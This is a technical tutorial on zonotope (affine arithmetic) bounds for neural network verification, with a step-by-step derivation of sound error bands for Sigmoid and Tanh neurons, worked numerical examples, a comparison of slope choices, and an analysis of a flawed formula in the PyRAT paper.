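# Zonotope Bounds for Neural Network Activations: Enclosing Sigmoid and Other Nonlinear Functions with Noise Symbols

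## What a zonotope is and why activation functions need an error term

Zonotope analysis computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output. It takes a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and computes a region that contains every output the network can produce from that set. Engineers use such regions to prove that a network stays within safe limits. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used them to measure how closely researchers' simplified replacements for parts of a language model match the model itself.

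The method is named after the shape of the region, a zonotope, which is a convex solid with flat faces and a centre of symmetry. In the plane, a zonotope is a polygon whose sides come in parallel pairs of equal length.

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into a new list, and the individual numbers are the values of the *neurons*. In a linear layer, every new neuron is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant (mathematicians call such a function affine). An *activation function* then acts on each neuron separately. Three are common:

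- ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative values by 0 and leaves the others alone.
- Sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
- Tanh(x) = (e^x - e^(-x)) / (e^x + e^(-x)), which equals 2 Sigmoid(2x) - 1 and rises from -1 to 1.

Without activation functions, the chain would be equivalent to a single linear layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. A network therefore needs them to learn anything complicated, but they are also the only layers in such a chain that zonotopes cannot handle exactly.

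### The task, and what "sound" means

Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, define the task as proving that, for a network N, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. One of their examples uses ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where the score for "clear of conflict" must never exceed 1500 if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. For images, the usual property is local robustness, where X is a small box around one image and Y is the set of outputs that give the image its original label.

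Testing cannot settle such a question because there are too many possible inputs. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) took a small image of a handwritten 8 in which 84 pixels were bright enough to be brightened further, and counted more than 10^1154 ways to brighten them. Computing the exact set of outputs is also impractical in general, since the problem is NP-complete even for networks that use only ReLU. Zonotope analysis therefore computes a somewhat larger region that contains the exact set.

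A bound is *sound* if it is guaranteed to contain every value the real network can produce. For a single layer f, this means that whenever a point x lies in the region before the layer, f(x) lies in the region computed after it. The region after one layer is the starting region for the next, so if every layer's bound is sound, the bound for the whole network is sound too.

If the final region lies inside Y, the property holds for every input in X. If part of the region lies outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the points outside Y. In that case PyRAT, the verification tool that Lemesle and colleagues describe, returns "unknown" unless it has found an input that violates the property. A method can always stay sound by returning an enormous region, but it is hard to keep the region small enough to prove the property.

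### Why intervals are not enough

The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore formalised in the 1960s. It stores only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. ReLU, Sigmoid and Tanh never decrease, so each such function f maps the interval [l, u] exactly to [f(l), f(u)].

Interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of a sum or difference. *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003) gives the extreme case of x - x, where x lies in [2, 5]. The answer is 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts the highest value from the lowest and the lowest from the highest, which gives [2 - 5, 5 - 2] = [-3, 3]. This happens because the subtraction rule receives two copies of [2, 5] and has no information that they represent the same quantity.

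Starting from a smaller interval does not help much either. For x(10 - x) with x in [3, 5], interval arithmetic gives [15, 35], which is five times as wide as the true range [21, 25]. If the input is narrowed to [3.9, 4.1], the result is still five times too wide. These factors tend to multiply in a long calculation such as a neural network. A network also contains many expressions that behave like x - x, because all the neurons in a layer take their inputs from the same neurons in the layer before.

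### Noise symbols, affine forms and zonotopes

Affine arithmetic, the subject of Stolfi and de Figueiredo's paper, repairs this by writing each quantity as

x = x0 + x1 ε1 + x2 ε2 + ... + xn εn.

The coefficients x0, ..., xn are known numbers. The ε's, called *noise symbols*, are unknown numbers between -1 and 1, and each represents one independent source of uncertainty. The whole expression is an *affine form*, and x0 is its centre. A noise symbol that appears in several affine forms has the same value in all of them. At any moment, some single choice of values for the noise symbols makes every affine form equal to the true quantity it represents.

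Getting from an interval to an affine form is easy. The interval [a, b] becomes

(a + b)/2 + ((b - a)/2) ε,

where ε is a noise symbol that occurs nowhere else. So [2, 5] becomes 3.5 + 1.5 ε1, and x - x is now (3.5 + 1.5 ε1) - (3.5 + 1.5 ε1), which is exactly 0. A box of inputs needs one noise symbol per coordinate. An image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with its own small range, starts with 784 of them.

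The way back is just as short. The lowest and highest values of an affine form are

l = x0 - r and u = x0 + r, with r = |x1| + |x2| + ... + |xn|,

because each noise symbol is free to go to whichever end, -1 or 1, pushes the total furthest. When the quantity is about to enter an activation function, [l, u] is its *input interval*.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo illustrate the value of shared symbols with two quantities, x = 20 - 4ε1 + 2ε3 + 3ε4 and y = 10 - 2ε1 + ε2 - ε4. Laid out as a table, their coefficients are:

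| | centre | ε1 | ε2 | ε3 | ε4 | range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | -4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | [11, 29] |
| y | 10 | -2 | 1 | 0 | -1 | [6, 14] |

The value of x can be anything from 11 to 29 and y anything from 6 to 14, but not every pair in the rectangle formed by these ranges can occur. For example, if x is 29, then ε1 must be -1 and ε3 and ε4 must both be 1. This leaves y = 11 + ε2, so y can only lie between 10 and 12. The possible pairs fill an eight-sided polygon of area 100, while the rectangle has area 144.

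That polygon is a zonotope. A *zonotope* is the set of joint values that several affine forms take as their shared noise symbols vary over [-1, 1]. The column of coefficients for a noise symbol is its *generator*, which is (-4, -2) for ε1. Sliding a point back and forth from the centre (20, 10) along this generator traces a line segment, and sliding that segment along the generator of ε2 sweeps out a parallelogram. Each further generator that points in a new direction adds another pair of parallel sides.

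Papers define a zonotope by its rows or by its columns. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) treats it as a sequence of affine forms, while *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats it as a centre plus a matrix of generators, but both describe the same set. The meaning of "generator" also varies. Lemesle and colleagues use it for a single coefficient, and Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses it for the noise symbol itself.

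The smaller joint set helps when a property compares two quantities, such as whether x is always greater than y in the example above. The separate ranges put x - y in [-3, 23], which is not enough to tell. Subtracting the affine forms gives 10 - 2ε1 - ε2 + 2ε3 + 4ε4, whose range is [1, 19], so x is always greater than y. Verifying a classifier routinely involves such comparisons, because the classifier assigns the label with the highest score. For these properties, PyRAT adds a layer at the end of the network that computes the differences between scores, and checks those differences.

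### Linear layers are exact

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b. If the zonotope before the layer has centre c and generator matrix G, with one generator per column, the zonotope after it has centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) states the rule in this form. The rule needs no new noise symbols and also covers convolutional layers, which are weighted sums with many weights equal to zero.

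The result is exact, apart from computer rounding error. Each choice of values for the noise symbols gives one point before the layer and one point after it, and the second is the layer's output for the first. The new zonotope therefore contains the images of all the old points and no others.

Gehr and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand. Four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), enter a layer whose first output is 2x1 - x2. The true outputs are -1, 1, -1 and 2, so the property "the first output is at least -2" holds. The tightest box around the four points has x1 in [0, 2] and x2 in [1, 3]. From that box, interval arithmetic gives [-3, 3] and fails to prove the property. A zonotope that also covers the four points is

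x1 = 1 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2, x2 = 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3.

Here 2x1 - x2 equals 0.5ε1 + ε2 - 0.5ε3. Its range is [-2, 2], and the property holds. The lower bound is -2, although the lowest actual output is -1. The layer added none of this slack, which was already there because a zonotope around four isolated points has to include all the space between them.

### The general rule for everything else

An activation function breaks this pattern. If x is an affine form, Sigmoid(x) is a curved function of the noise symbols, and no affine form equals it. Stolfi and de Figueiredo give a rule that works for any function f that is not affine:

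1. Choose an affine function that stays reasonably close to f over the input interval. For a function of one variable this is a straight line, αx + ζ.
2. Find a number d at least as large as the biggest gap between f and that line anywhere on the input interval.
3. Return αx + ζ + d εnew, where εnew is a noise symbol that has not appeared before.

The result is sound because, whatever values the old noise symbols have, the true output is at most d away from the line, so some value of εnew between -1 and 1 gives it exactly. On a graph, the curve lies in an *error band* between two parallel lines, and d is the band's *half-width*, half its vertical height. Any line gives a sound band if d is large enough, but a badly chosen line makes the band wider than necessary.

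ReLU on the input interval [-1, 1] makes the simplest example, and Albarghouthi works it out. Let x = ε1 and take the line 0.5x + 0.25. The gap between ReLU and this line is largest at -1, 0 and 1, where it is 0.25 each time. The output is therefore

y = 0.25 + 0.5ε1 + 0.25ε2,

with ε2 as the fresh noise symbol. Sigmoid takes more calculation, because the points where its curve strays furthest from the line depend on the input interval.

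The same rule covers functions of several quantities. Stolfi and de Figueiredo multiply 30 - 4ε1 + 2ε2 by 20 + 3ε1 + ε3. The product has an affine part, 600 + 10ε1 + 40ε2 + 30ε3, and a leftover, (-4ε1 + 2ε2)(3ε1 + ε3), whose absolute value is at most 6 × 4 = 24. Replacing the leftover with 24ε4 gives the range [496, 704]. The true range is [528, 675], and interval arithmetic gives [384, 864].

### What the fresh noise symbol loses

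In the ReLU example, ε1 determines y, and solving for ε2 gives ε2 = 2|ε1| - 1, so ε2 is not really a new source of uncertainty. The affine form does not record this equation, so every later step lets ε2 take any value in [-1, 1] regardless of ε1. The zonotope therefore includes the combination ε1 = -1, ε2 = -1, which gives y = -0.5, even though ReLU never returns a negative number. The true value of ε2 when ε1 = -1 is 1, which gives y = 0.

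The loss can bring back the problem that affine forms were meant to solve. If two ReLU neurons receive the same input x, the true difference between their outputs is 0. But the standard analysis encloses each neuron separately, so the second neuron introduces its own symbol ε3. When one output is subtracted from the other, the ε1 terms cancel but the error terms do not, which leaves 0.25ε2 - 0.25ε3, with the range [-0.5, 0.5]. Plain intervals would give the wider range [-1, 1].

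For this reason Stolfi and de Figueiredo treat the size of the new coefficient as a measure of the information the step loses. How fast it shrinks as the input interval narrows depends on the function. For a smooth function such as Sigmoid or Tanh, a well-chosen line has an error roughly proportional to the square of the interval's width, so halving the width cuts the error to about a quarter. ReLU has a corner at 0, and on an interval [-r, r] the error is r/4, so halving the width only halves the error.

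Zonotopes thus pass through weighted sums exactly and lose information at the activation functions, while the reverse is true of intervals. Since a network combines its neurons' values again in every linear layer, zonotopes are usually the better choice, provided that the error bands are narrow.

### Where the method comes from

*Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics* (Comba and Stolfi, 1993) introduced affine arithmetic for tasks such as ray tracing, where long calculations made ordinary intervals too wide to be useful. Albarghouthi credits Girard with bringing zonotopes into verification in 2005, for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Gehr and colleagues applied them to neural networks in 2018 with AI2, which handled networks of up to 53,000 neurons but supported only ReLU and max pooling (a layer that keeps the largest of several values).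 For each ReLU, AI2 split the zonotope at zero and merged the pieces afterwards, which was slow and imprecise. Later that year, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues) presented DeepZ, which replaced the splitting with a direct formula for the error band and added formulas for Sigmoid and Tanh. DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties tested on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, taking 133 seconds each on average. Two current tools that build on zonotopes are PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich. They came third and sixth respectively among thirteen tools in the 2026 round of the field's annual competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, also bounds activation functions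 with straight lines, but combines those bounds with an extensive search that splits the problem into smaller cases.

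## Enclosing one Sigmoid neuron step by step

The general rule for enclosing an activation function requires a straight line close to the function and a bound on the gap between them. For Sigmoid, written σ(x), a convenient line is the *chord*, which meets the curve at both ends of the input interval. Its slope takes one division to compute, and an exact formula gives the points where the curve is furthest from it. Other slopes give different error bands, sometimes narrower ones, but the reasoning is nearly the same.

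### The procedure

Suppose the neuron receives the affine form x = x0 + x1 ε1 + ... + xn εn.

1. Read off the input interval. With r = |x1| + ... + |xn|, the ends are l = x0 - r and u = x0 + r.
2. Compute the slope of the chord, a = (σ(u) - σ(l)) / (u - l).
3. Find the points where the curve is parallel to the chord by solving σ'(x) = a. The solutions are x = ±2 artanh(√(1 - 4a)). Call the positive one x+ and the negative one x-.
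4. If x+ or x- lies outside [l, u], replace it by the nearer end of the interval.
5. Return y = ax + c + δ εnew, where εnew is a fresh noise symbol and

c = (σ(x+) + σ(x-) - a(x+ + x-)) / 2,

δ = (σ(x+) - σ(x-) - a(x+ - x-)) / 2.

In the last step, the term ax multiplies the whole affine form by a, so the output has centre a x0 + c, coefficients a x1, ..., a xn on the old symbols, and coefficient δ on the new symbol.

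The inverse of Tanh is artanh(q) = ½ ln((1 + q)/(1 - q)), so step 3 requires one square root and one logarithm, without searching or sampling.

### Where the curve strays furthest from the chord

Write the chord as ax + k, where k = σ(l) - al is its height at x = 0. The residual is the curve minus the chord:

g(x) = σ(x) - ax - k.

The difference between σ(x) and the chord equals 0 at l and u, because the chord meets the curve there. Its largest and smallest values on the interval must occur at an end or at a point where its derivative, σ'(x) - a, is zero.

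Sigmoid has the convenient property that σ'(x) = σ(x)(1 - σ(x)). Setting this equal to a gives a quadratic equation for s = σ(x), namely s(1 - s) = a, with the solutions

s = (1 ± √(1 - 4a)) / 2.

Sigmoid is a rescaled Tanh, with σ(x) = (1 + tanh(x/2)) / 2. Comparing the two expressions for σ(x) gives tanh(x/2) = ±√(1 - 4a), which leads to the formula in step 3. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) also uses this link with Tanh to derive the formula.

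The square root is always real because the chord's slope lies strictly between 0 and 1/4 whenever l < u. The chord's slope is the average of Sigmoid's slope over the interval, and Sigmoid's slope is positive everywhere and reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at x = 0.

Let q = √(1 - 4a) and x* = 2 artanh(q). The two solutions are then -x* and x*. Between these points the curve is steeper than the chord, and outside them it is flatter. From left to right, the residual therefore falls until -x*, rises until x*, and then falls again. This pattern explains the endpoint rule in step 4.

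### Both points inside, or only one

If -x* and x* both lie inside [l, u], the residual starts at 0, dips to its lowest value at -x*, climbs to its highest value at x* and returns to 0 at u. Both solutions are then the true extreme points. The formulas for c and δ also become simpler, because σ(x*) + σ(-x*) = 1 and the two points add up to 0:

c = 1/2 and δ = q/2 - a x*.

The centre is exactly 1/2 even if the interval is not symmetric around 0.

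If -x* lies to the left of l, the residual rises from 0 at l to its peak at x*, then falls back to 0 at u. The curve never goes below the chord, so the smallest residual is 0, and the procedure takes x- = l. Taking x- = u would give the same c and δ, since the residual is also 0 there. Similarly, if x* lies to the right of u, the curve never rises above the chord, and the procedure takes x+ = u.

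An interval entirely on one side of 0 always belongs to this second kind. If l ≥ 0, for example, the interval cannot contain the negative solution. The curve bends downwards to the right of 0, so it lies above any chord drawn there, and it bends upwards to the left of 0, so it lies below any chord there.

An interval that contains 0 may still contain only one of the two points, so the signs of l and u are not enough to tell which points are inside. A reliable test is to compare the curve's slope at each end with the chord's slope a. The point -x* lies inside exactly when σ'(l) < a, because the curve is then flatter than the chord at l and dips below it. Likewise, x* lies inside exactly when σ'(u) < a. For l = -1, the curve's slope at l is 0.1966, and the chord becomes flatter than that once u passes about 2.22. The interval [-1, 2] therefore contains both points, while [-1, 3] contains only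 the positive one.

At least one of the points always lies between l and u. Otherwise the residual would only rise or only fall over that interval, and it could not be 0 at both ends.

Skipping step 4 would still give a sound band, since a point outside the interval can only widen the computed range of residuals, but the band can be much wider than necessary. On [1, 3], the slope is 0.1108 and the solutions are ±1.929. Replacing -1.929 with 1 gives a half-width of 0.0196. Keeping -1.929 gives 0.1595, about eight times as large, because the calculation then includes part of the curve outside the neuron's input interval.

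### Why the formulas are right and the result is sound

By the definition of the residual, σ(x) = ax + (k + g(x)). The bracket equals σ(x) - ax, so on the input interval it lies between

σ(x-) - a x- and σ(x+) - a x+.

The usual conversion from an interval to an affine form sets c to the midpoint of these two numbers and δ to half the distance between them. The chord's height k no longer appears in either formula, so there is no need to compute it.

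Soundness follows as in the general rule. Step 1 guarantees that x lies in [l, u], so σ(x) - ax lies between c - δ and c + δ. The output form equals σ(x) when the new symbol has the value

εnew = (σ(x) - ax - c) / δ.

This value always lies between -1 and 1.

The argument extends to a whole layer. The old symbols keep their values and each neuron has its own new symbol, so choosing a value for one neuron's new symbol never conflicts with the choice for another. The zonotope after the layer therefore contains the true output vector for every point in the zonotope before it.

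*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) states the same requirement in terms of pairs. The two affine forms must together allow every input-output pair (x, σ(x)) on the curve. This is stronger than requiring the output range to contain the true outputs, because it also preserves the link between a neuron's output and its input.

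For the slope a, δ is the smallest possible half-width. The curve touches the upper edge of the band at x+ and the lower edge at x-, so a narrower band would cut off at least one of those points.

### A symmetric interval: [-3, 3]

Let the input be x = 2ε1 - ε2. Its centre is 0 and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 3, so the input interval is [-3, 3].

- The values at the ends are σ(-3) = 0.0474 and σ(3) = 0.9526.
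- The slope is a = 0.9051 / 6 = 0.1509.
- The square root is √(1 - 4a) = 0.6297, which gives x± = ±1.482. Both points are inside the interval.
- The curve has the values 0.8149 and 0.1851 at these points, so c = 0.5 and δ = (0.6297 - 0.1509 × 2.964) / 2 = 0.0913.

The output form is

y = 0.5 + 0.3017ε1 - 0.1509ε2 + 0.0913ε3.

As a check, let ε1 = 1 and ε2 = 0, so that x = 2. The true output is σ(2) = 0.8808. Without the ε3 term, the form gives 0.8017, which is 0.0791 too low. The ε3 term equals this difference when ε3 = 0.87.

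The range of y is [-0.0439, 1.0439], although the true outputs lie between 0.0474 and 0.9526. The band has the same slope as the chord, so it extends past the true range by δ at each end. These bounds are sound, but they include values below 0 and above 1, which Sigmoid can never produce. A flatter slope avoids this but makes the band wider.

### A lopsided interval: [-1, 3]

Now let x = 1 + 1.5ε1 + 0.5ε2, with the input interval [-1, 3].

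- The values at the ends are σ(-1) = 0.2689 and σ(3) = 0.9526.
- The slope is a = 0.6836 / 4 = 0.1709.
- The solutions are ±1.273. The positive one is inside, so x+ = 1.273. The negative one is just outside, so x- = -1.
- At x+, σ(x) - ax is 0.7812 - 0.2175 = 0.5637. At x-, it is 0.2689 + 0.1709 = 0.4398.
- The midpoint of these two numbers is c = 0.5018, and half their difference is δ = 0.0619.

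The output's centre is 0.1709 × 1 + 0.5018 = 0.6727, and the complete form is

y = 0.6727 + 0.2564ε1 + 0.0855ε2 + 0.0619ε3.

Its range is [0.2689, 1.0764]. The lower bound is exact this time because the lower edge of the band is the chord, which meets the curve at x = -1. The upper bound exceeds σ(3) by 2δ, the full height of the band.

The following values are useful for testing an implementation. An asterisk marks an extreme point that step 4 moved to an end of the interval.

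| input interval | a | x- | x+ | c | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [-1, 1] | 0.2311 | -0.565 | 0.565 | 0.5 | 0.0071 |
| [-3, 3] | 0.1509 | -1.482 | 1.482 | 0.5 | 0.0913 |
| [-10, 10] | 0.0500 | -2.887 | 2.887 | 0.5 | 0.3029 |
| [-1, 3] | 0.1709 | -1* | 1.273 | 0.5018 | 0.0619 |
| [-3, 1] | 0.1709 | -1.273 | 1* | 0.4982 | 0.0619 |
| [1, 3] | 0.1108 | 1* | 1.929 | 0.6399 | 0.0196 |

Since σ(-x) = 1 - σ(x), negating the interval [-1, 3] to get [-3, 1] leaves a and δ unchanged and replaces c with 1 - c, as the two rows show.

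On symmetric intervals, the chord approximation gets worse quickly as the interval widens. Going from [-1, 1] to [-3, 3] triples the interval's width but makes the band's half-width about 13 times as large. Near 0, the error grows with the cube of the interval's width, faster than the square that is typical of smooth functions, because Sigmoid has no curvature at 0. This also makes the band very narrow on small intervals around 0. On very wide intervals, the half-width approaches 0.5, and the band gives hardly more information than the fact that Sigmoid lies between 0 and 1.

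### Tanh

For Tanh, the same steps work with a different formula for the extreme points. The derivative of Tanh is 1 - tanh(x)^2. Setting it equal to the chord slope a gives tanh(x) = ±√(1 - a), so

x = ±artanh(√(1 - a)).

The slope now lies between 0 and 1. If both solutions are inside the input interval, then c = 0 and δ = √(1 - a) - a artanh(√(1 - a)). The endpoint rule and the soundness proof carry over because they depend only on the curve's S shape.

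For Tanh on [-1.5, 1.5], the slope is 0.6034, the extreme points are ±0.741 and the half-width is 0.1826. These numbers follow from the Sigmoid example on [-3, 3] because Tanh(x) = 2 Sigmoid(2x) - 1, which makes the slope four times as large, puts the extreme points half as far from 0 and doubles the half-width. A program that can enclose Sigmoid therefore needs no separate code for Tanh.

### When the interval is a single point

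If l = u, the formula for the slope becomes 0/0. This happens when every coefficient in the neuron's affine form is zero, so the neuron has the same value for all inputs in the set. The correct output is the constant σ(x0), with no new noise symbol.

Intervals that are merely very narrow need some care too. A computer then subtracts two nearly equal values of σ, and rounding can push the computed slope above 1/4, in which case the square root in step 3 fails. A simple fallback is to use slope 0 with

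c = (σ(l) + σ(u)) / 2 and δ = (σ(u) - σ(l)) / 2.

This is the plain interval bound written as an affine form. It discards the link between input and output, but that loses little on such a narrow interval. Rounding in the other steps has smaller effects, but it can make the band slightly too narrow, so a strictly sound program must also round outwards.

### The chord in published work

Trapiello and colleagues describe the chord construction for any function of one variable with a continuous derivative. Their formulas for the centre and half-width are the same as those in step 5. To find the extreme points, they compare the residual at all points where the function is parallel to the chord and at one end of the interval, since the residual is equal at both ends. Their example is sin(x) with x = 0.5 + 0.5ε1, which they enclose by 0.45 + 0.42ε1 + 0.03ε4. The chord on [0, 1] has slope 0.8415,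 and the sine curve is parallel to it at x = 0.571. The gap there is 0.06, and half of it is the coefficient of ε4. They apply the construction to the equations of the physical system that a neural network controls, but use a flatter slope for the network's own Sigmoid and Tanh neurons.

Koller and colleagues, from the Munich group that develops CORA, do use the chord for the neurons. Instead of using the endpoint rule, they evaluate σ(x) - ax at l, u and whichever of the two solutions lie inside the interval, then take the smallest and largest results. For a chord, this gives the same band as step 4. It also works for any other line with a positive slope, where the residuals at l and u can differ, so both need checking.

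Earlier methods fitted polynomials to samples of the function, which was too slow for training networks to be easy to verify. Such training must enclose every neuron again at each step, for many inputs at once on a graphics processor. It also requires computing how c and δ respond to small changes in the input set. The exact formulas help with this too, because at an extreme point inside the interval the curve is parallel to the chord. A slight shift in the point therefore has no first-order effect on the error, and only the change in slope matters.

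The paper's pseudocode mistakenly shifts the centre twice. It moves the centre by the average of the smallest and largest errors, then adds the error interval with an operation that moves the centre by the same amount again. On [-3, 3] this would centre the band at height 1 when x = 0, although σ(0) = 0.5. The formulas in the appendix correctly make the shift only once.

The formula in *From Points to Sets* by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) does too. It uses the chord for Tanh and takes the errors from Koller and colleagues. Wu and colleagues study a simulated quadrotor that must carry a hanging load through a gate. A network with two Tanh layers compresses the craft's 16 state variables to 8 numbers, which a controller uses to check whether the craft is safe. Because sensors never measure the state exactly, they send a zonotope of possible states through the network and act on the worst case.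 The craft passed through the gate without a collision in all five trials, compared with one of five when the controller checked only the estimated state and two of five with a fixed safety margin. Five trials are very few, and they do not prove that the flight is safe. The enclosure of the network is sound, but the errors in the simplified model of the craft's motion were too large for the guarantee to apply to the craft itself.

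### The formula printed in the PyRAT paper

Lemesle and colleagues also choose the chord for Sigmoid in PyRAT. They build on Uewichitrapochana (2013), in *Signed-symmetric function approximation in affine arithmetic*, which identifies needlessly large coefficients on new noise symbols as a major cause of growing error. But the formula printed in the version of their paper dated 8 September 2025 gives a coefficient that is too small. In the notation used above, it is

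y = ax + b/2 + (δ/2) εnew, with b = k + c.

The slope a and the number δ are defined as in steps 2 and 5. Since δ is already half the height of the band, dividing it by 2 leaves only a quarter of the height. The centre is also wrong, because c already accounts for the height of the chord. Adding k counts that height twice, and halving the sum only partly corrects this.

On [-3, 3], k and c are both 0.5, so b/2 happens to give the right centre. The printed coefficient is 0.0457, but the curve departs from the chord by up to 0.0913. At x = 1.482, the upper edge of the printed band is 0.7692, while Sigmoid is 0.8149. A verifier using this band could declare a false property proved.

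On [-1, 3], the centre is also wrong. The chord has k = 0.4398, which gives b/2 = 0.4708 instead of 0.5018, and the printed coefficient is 0.0310 instead of 0.0619. The band therefore covers only the lower half of the correct one. At x = 1.273, the sigmoid is 0.7812, above the band's upper edge of 0.7193.

The printed band misses part of the curve on every interval with l < u. Its centre lies midway between the chord and the centre of the correct band, and its half-width is half the correct one, so it reaches exactly half as far above and below the chord as the curve does.

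Next to this formula, the paper gives the same result as a list of coefficients, but with b/2 instead of δ/2 for the new symbol. On [-3, 3] that coefficient is 0.5. The band then does contain the curve, but it is more than five times as wide as necessary. The paper's ReLU formula has b/2 in both places, so the b/2 here may have been carried over from it. The correct version is y = ax + c + δ εnew, with the paper's own definition of δ.

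The paper's endpoint rule is also incomplete because it covers only intervals on one side of 0: it sets x- = l if l > 0 and x+ = u if u < 0. On [-1, 3], the curve never goes below the chord, so the reader has to work out that the point "furthest below" the chord must be an end of the interval.

These errors are in the printed text. PyRAT is closed-source, so outsiders cannot compare the formula with the code. Lemesle and colleagues report that PyRAT was one of only two tools assessed as correct on a benchmark that hides counterexamples from verifiers, which suggests that the code does not contain the errors.

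## Choosing the slope of the error band

Every slope gives a sound error band if the centre and half-width match it, so the choice of slope affects only how useful the band is. Three choices matter in practice:

- The chord slope a needs no search.
- The *minimax slope* gives the narrowest possible band. It is also called the Chebyshev choice.
- The *min-range slope* gives the narrowest band among those whose outputs run exactly from σ(l) to σ(u).

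For Sigmoid, the min-range slope is always below the chord slope, and the minimax slope is equal to or above it. Raising the slope towards the minimax value narrows the band but extends the outputs further past the true range.

### How the half-width depends on the slope

For a given slope s, the constant c is the midpoint between the largest and smallest values of the residual σ(x) - sx over the input interval, and the half-width δ(s) is half the difference between them. As with the chord, these values can occur only at the ends of the interval or at points inside it where the curve has slope s.

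The function δ(s) is convex, so its graph against s never bends downwards. To see why, fix two points p and q in the interval. Their residuals differ by

σ(p) - σ(q) - s(p - q),

which is a straight line when plotted against s. The spread of the residual is the largest of these differences over all pairs of points, and the upper outline of a family of straight lines is always convex. A search for the lowest point therefore cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

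On [-3, 3], the half-width is 0.4526 for slope 0, which gives the plain interval bound. It falls to 0.0913 at the chord slope of 0.1509 and reaches its minimum of 0.0626 at slope 0.1717. It then rises steeply, and at 0.25, the slope of the tangent at the middle of the interval, it is 0.2974, more than three times the chord's half-width.

Some papers minimise the area of the band instead of its half-width. On a graph of output against input, the band is a parallelogram with vertical sides of length 2δ, so its area is 2δ(u - l). Since the neuron's input interval fixes u - l, both criteria pick the same slope.

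The best slope for one neuron may not be the best for bounding the network's output. The method in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) therefore adjusts the slopes to tighten the output bound. For each slope it tries, it computes the offset that makes the line a valid upper or lower bound, so the relaxation stays sound throughout.

### When the chord is already the best line

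A line is the minimax fit to a continuous curve on an interval exactly when its error reaches its maximum size at three or more points, with signs that alternate from left to right. This classical result is called the alternation theorem.

Half of the proof is short. Suppose the curve reaches its greatest distance from a line at three successive points, lying below the line at the first, above it at the second, and below it at the third. A line with a smaller maximum error would have to be lower than this one at the outer points and higher at the middle one. The two lines would then cross twice, but distinct lines cross at most once.

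On [-1, 3], the only extreme point is the positive one, x+, and the curve never goes below the chord. The middle line of the band is parallel to the chord and δ above it. The curve is δ below this line at l, δ above it at x+ and δ below it again at u. These three errors are equal in size and alternate in sign, so the chord slope is the minimax slope. The same argument applies to any function that is convex or concave on the whole interval, such as the exponential.

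If both extreme points lie inside the interval, the curve touches the edges of the chord's band only at x- and x+, so tilting the band can make it narrower. Raising the slope by a small amount t changes the residual at x+ by -t x+ and the residual at x- by -t x-. Since x+ is further to the right, the gap between the two residuals shrinks by t(x+ - x-). The minimax slope is therefore greater than the chord's slope.

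It is also at most 1/4, Sigmoid's steepest slope. Beyond that, the residual falls all the way from l to u, and a steeper line only makes it fall further. A bisection between a and 1/4 finds the best value:

1. Take the midpoint s of the remaining range of slopes.
2. Compute σ(x) - sx at the ends of the interval and at whichever of ±2 artanh(√(1 - 4s)) lie inside it.
3. If the largest value occurs to the right of the smallest, the slope is too low, so discard the lower half of the range. If it occurs to the left, discard the upper half.
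4. Repeat, then compute c and δ for the final slope.

Twenty rounds of search determine the slope to within one ten-millionth. Stopping earlier is also safe, because c and δ are computed for whatever slope the search has reached.

For [-3, 3], the search gives a slope of 0.1717. The resulting line's error reaches its maximum size at -3, -1.264, 1.264 and 3, with alternating signs. The error band's half-width is 0.0626, which is 31% smaller than with the chord's slope. The gain depends on symmetry. The interval [-1, 2] also contains both extreme points, but the negative one is very close to the left endpoint, and the best slope only reduces the half-width from 0.0274 to 0.0273.

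### DeepZ's slope and its theorem

Singh and colleagues chose a much flatter line for Sigmoid and Tanh in DeepZ. They required the outputs of the band to run exactly from σ(l) to σ(u), with no overshoot, and then looked for the smallest area. Their Theorem 3.2 gives the slope

λ = min(σ'(l), σ'(u)),

the slope of the curve at its flatter end. The centre and half-width are

c = (σ(u) + σ(l) - λ(u + l)) / 2,

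δ = (σ(u) - σ(l) - λ(u - l)) / 2.

The requirement on the outputs limits the slope. If the band rises, its lowest output is the height of the lower edge at l, which must equal σ(l). The lower edge therefore starts on the curve and would cross above it if it rose faster than the curve does there, so the slope can be at most σ'(l). The same argument for the upper edge at u gives the limit σ'(u). The slope cannot be negative, because a lower edge that falls from σ(l) would produce outputs below σ(l) at u.

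Every slope from 0 up to λ does work. Sigmoid is steepest at 0 and flattens on both sides, so its smallest slope on any interval occurs at one of the ends. The curve is then at least as steep as the band everywhere, and the residual never falls. Its smallest value is at l and its largest at u. The area of a band with slope s is therefore

A(s) = (σ(u) - σ(l) - s(u - l)) (u - l).

This decreases as s grows, so the largest allowed slope gives the smallest area, which completes the proof.

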